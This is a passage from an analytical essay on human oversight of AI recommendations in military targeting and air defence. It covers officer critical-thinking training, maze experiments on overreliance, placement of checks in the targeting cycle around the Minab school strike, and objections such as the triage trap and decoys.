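2. A mistake would be costly.
3. The situation is unusual or something about it does not add up.

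The conditions roughly match *D*, *A* and *p* in the break-even rule, but an officer can apply them without doing any arithmetic.

The researchers based the training on interviews about real incidents, which showed that experienced officers were better at finding time to think. Less experienced officers tended to stop thinking as soon as their ship came within the textbook range of the opponent's weapons. Experienced officers asked at what range that opponent had actually fired in the past, and prepared a response in case they were wrong.

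Officers who had time to think learned to imagine that an infallible crystal ball had shown their conclusion to be wrong, and to explain how the evidence could still look as it did. The crystal ball then ruled out that explanation, so they had to think of another. This is stricter than asking only how an answer could be wrong, because it requires more than one explanation.

In one of the incidents, an aircraft approached an American cruiser from the direction of Iran, flying low and not responding to IFF. Everything except its slow speed suggested an attack. An officer considered four reasons why an attacker might fly slowly, found none convincing and held fire. The officer then used the ship's fire-control radar to warn the aircraft, which immediately switched on its IFF and turned out to be friendly. Thinking helped because it led to an action that produced new evidence. A radar warning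 might not have saved the Tornado, whose IFF was faulty.

Cohen and colleagues tested the whole training course twice, using simulated missions that they paused three times to ask written questions.

| | Surface Warfare Officers School | Naval Postgraduate School |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 60, of whom 40 had the training | 35, all trained |
| Length of training | 90 minutes | Two sessions of two hours |
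| Comparison | Trained and untrained officers | The same officers before and after |
| Conflicting evidence identified per pause | 1.4 against 0.9 | 2.6 against 1.6 |
| Agreement with an expert, one mission | 77% against 43% | 81% against 60% |
| Agreement with an expert, other mission | No change | No change |

Training clearly helped officers find evidence against an assessment when asked for it. Its effect on accuracy is less certain. Accuracy improved in only one of the two missions at each school, and at the second school the effect was significant at only one of the three pauses. The second school also had no untrained group, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The researchers counted an assessment as accurate if it matched that of the retired officer who had designed the missions.

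The trials did not measure the quick test separately, and could hardly have done so, because the simulation stopped while officers answered the questions and they lost no time by thinking. The researchers had also reduced the number of tracks and made some of the remaining ones more ambiguous, which favours training in careful thought.

The officers did not become less confident, though it is reasonable to worry that any training in self-doubt would have that effect. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, found the same in a test of similar training for the Army.

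More fundamentally, the quick test requires an officer to judge the risk of delay from the same information that may be wrong. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack, so applying the quick test would have led them to fire.

### Making the check easier

Forcing functions add work to accepting a recommendation, but designers can instead reduce the work of checking it. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

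They tested this with mazes. Participants had to work out which of four exits was the real one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In the largest mazes, an explanation that drew the route reduced overreliance. In small and medium mazes it made no clear difference, probably because the answer was not hard enough to check without it. Written directions for the same route ("left, up, right") worked no better than showing no explanation. In another of the studies, people followed fewer wrong AI answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

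In an exploratory analysis, the drawn route also raised overall accuracy in the largest mazes, which the 2021 forcing designs did not do. In the break-even rule, an easier check can raise *g* without raising *l* or *D*, because the same evidence helps people reject wrong answers and confirm right ones.

In another small study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this followed a wrong answer. But a real system that could detect its own mistake that reliably could avoid making it. Even the ordinary drawn routes were unusually helpful, because they always exposed the error. The stakes were also low, and some participants enjoyed the mazes.

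Targeting software could still make some checks much easier without knowing which entries are wrong. It could show the newest photograph of a building beside the one analysts first used to identify it, with the dates in large type and nearby schools from a public map. A reviewer might then notice the sports field at Minab within seconds. If people ignored the photographs, the designer could add a forcing step, such as asking the reviewer to describe what had changed, which would be a far better use of thirty seconds than waiting.

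### Where to put checks in the targeting cycle

A check at the final approval of a strike, the obvious place for one, comes late. Dorsey (2025) notes in *Proportionality under Pressure* that militaries are adding AI particularly to target development, capabilities analysis and mission execution. By the time a commander approves a strike, software may already have shaped the target list, the choice of weapon and the estimate of civilian harm.

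In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, proposes that commanders slow down decisions with irreversible consequences and let other parts of the kill chain run at machine speed. The Minab strike is a useful test of where slowing down would help, although one case can't show how often a check would succeed elsewhere.

| Point in the process | Check | Would it have caught the Minab error? |
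|---|---|---|
| Before nomination | An analyst identifies the building from recent images without seeing its label | Probably, if a mismatch blocked the entry |
| Before the list reaches the commander | Someone outside the strike team reviews entries based on old data | Probably, if commanders could not bypass the review |
| Before the campaign | A red team tries to disprove a sample of entries | Perhaps |
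| Final approval | The commander writes a one-sentence reason | Probably not |

**Blind identification before nomination** is a commit-first design in which the first answer is based on separate evidence. Satellite images would probably have exposed the mistake at Minab. But an analyst had already noticed it in 2019 and nothing changed, so a mismatch has to block the entry until someone resolves it. The method would also produce many false alarms, because a command post in an ordinary house looks like any other house. It is best used to show reviewers which labels depend on intelligence that no photograph can confirm.

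**Independent review of data age.** Software can easily find entries that nobody has verified for years. The Pentagon's platform already flagged such entries, but commanders reportedly bypassed its alerts. A stricter version would keep old entries off the target list until someone not responsible for meeting the schedule had cleared them. Like the nearly hard stop on drug orders, this could block necessary actions as well as mistaken ones. It would have blocked most of the first day's strikes if most of that day's list was out of date.

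Commanders might find that unacceptable and could reasonably ask for exceptions, but they would have to justify each one. Reviewers should also have to record what they saw in a recent image. Earlier reviews had missed the Minab error, so a new review date alone would not have shown that the information was right.

A red team is a group that deliberately argues against a plan or plays the opponent. It could apply the crystal ball to a target list by assuming that this building is no longer part of the base and looking for an explanation. The team could easily guess that someone had turned it into a school, and an internet search would have confirmed it.

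A red team could not examine every target in such depth. If it checked a random 100 of 1,000 entries, it would have only a 10% chance of picking the school. But if 2% of the entries were wrong, the sample would have a nearly 90% chance of including at least one error, from which commanders would learn that the whole list needed work. The team could improve its chances of finding the school by choosing more buildings in residential areas.

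Talbert suggests three safeguards for the final approval of a strike. Different people should find the target and authorise the strike, analysts should record a judgment before seeing the system's confidence, and the decision-maker should give a one-sentence reason. These are sensible but would probably not have helped at Minab. The person who found the target and the person who authorised the strike could have relied on the same database entry, and a commander could have written in good faith that the building belonged to a naval base. The reason would be more useful if it had to include the date and source of the evidence.

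The second safeguard is weaker than an ordinary commit-first design because analysts would still see the recommendation before recording their own judgment and could anchor on it.

Talbert accepts that some safeguards must be relaxed when a few seconds can make the difference between people living and dying. In missile defence, a compulsory wait or a written reason therefore makes little sense at the moment of firing. It is more useful to decide beforehand which kinds of track a battery may engage automatically, and whether its crew has a radio link to someone with a wider view of the airspace. Commanders can also revisit these settings during a war. When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, as they did over Kuwait in 2003, commanders can require confirmation for the types of track that the computer is most likely to misclassify and leave the rest on automatic.

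### Objections

Talbert's main objection applies to every check on a recommendation. Software may filter out options before anyone sees them, so a commander who carefully questions the one target on the screen will not discover the alternatives. Talbert calls this the triage trap and distinguishes it from automation bias, in which people can see the alternatives but give them too little weight.

Talbert describes a training exercise in which AI monitored a hotel's surveillance cameras. A role-player in a simple disguise slipped out of a side exit with their head lowered, and the software gave that camera feed a low priority. An analyst rewound the footage only after another sensor suggested that someone had left, and recognised the person by their uneven walk. Thinking harder about the feeds the software had promoted would not have helped.

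Talbert wants military doctrine to require systems to show competing hypotheses, alternative targets and their own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. That would help when the software generated the right alternative but ranked it low, though not when it never generated that alternative, as with a person whose disguise matches nothing it has learned. People could also regularly check a random sample of what the software discards. The break-even rule leaves out errors in this discarded material because it counts only recommendations that someone sees.

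Opponents can also learn what the software flags. Talbert cites reports of Chinese military exercises in which decoys drew strikes away from real weapons. The same tactic could defeat selective checks, because an opponent who knows what triggers a check can design a decoy that doesn't trigger one. This is another reason to make some checks random.

Incentives may matter more than any of these designs. Talbert argues that interface friction will fail if an organisation rewards only speed, because people will find workarounds or treat writing their reasons as a formality. The bypassed alerts before the Minab strike support this view. An organisation that counts targets struck per day should at least also count the errors its reviewers find, or the reviewers will appear only as a cause of delay.

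The break-even rule also faces a moral objection, because it puts a number on the harm of killing the wrong people. Dorsey warns that military software encourages people to reduce judgments about civilian harm to thresholds and estimates. This is dangerous if commanders use such numbers to decide whether a strike is acceptable, but much less troubling if they use them to decide whether to check a target again. The numbers also don't need to be precise. If 1% of a list of fixed buildings is wrong and the illustrative values of *g* and *l* are roughly right, a check is justified as long as the commander agrees that destroying the wrong building is more than 26 times as bad as striking the right one a day late.
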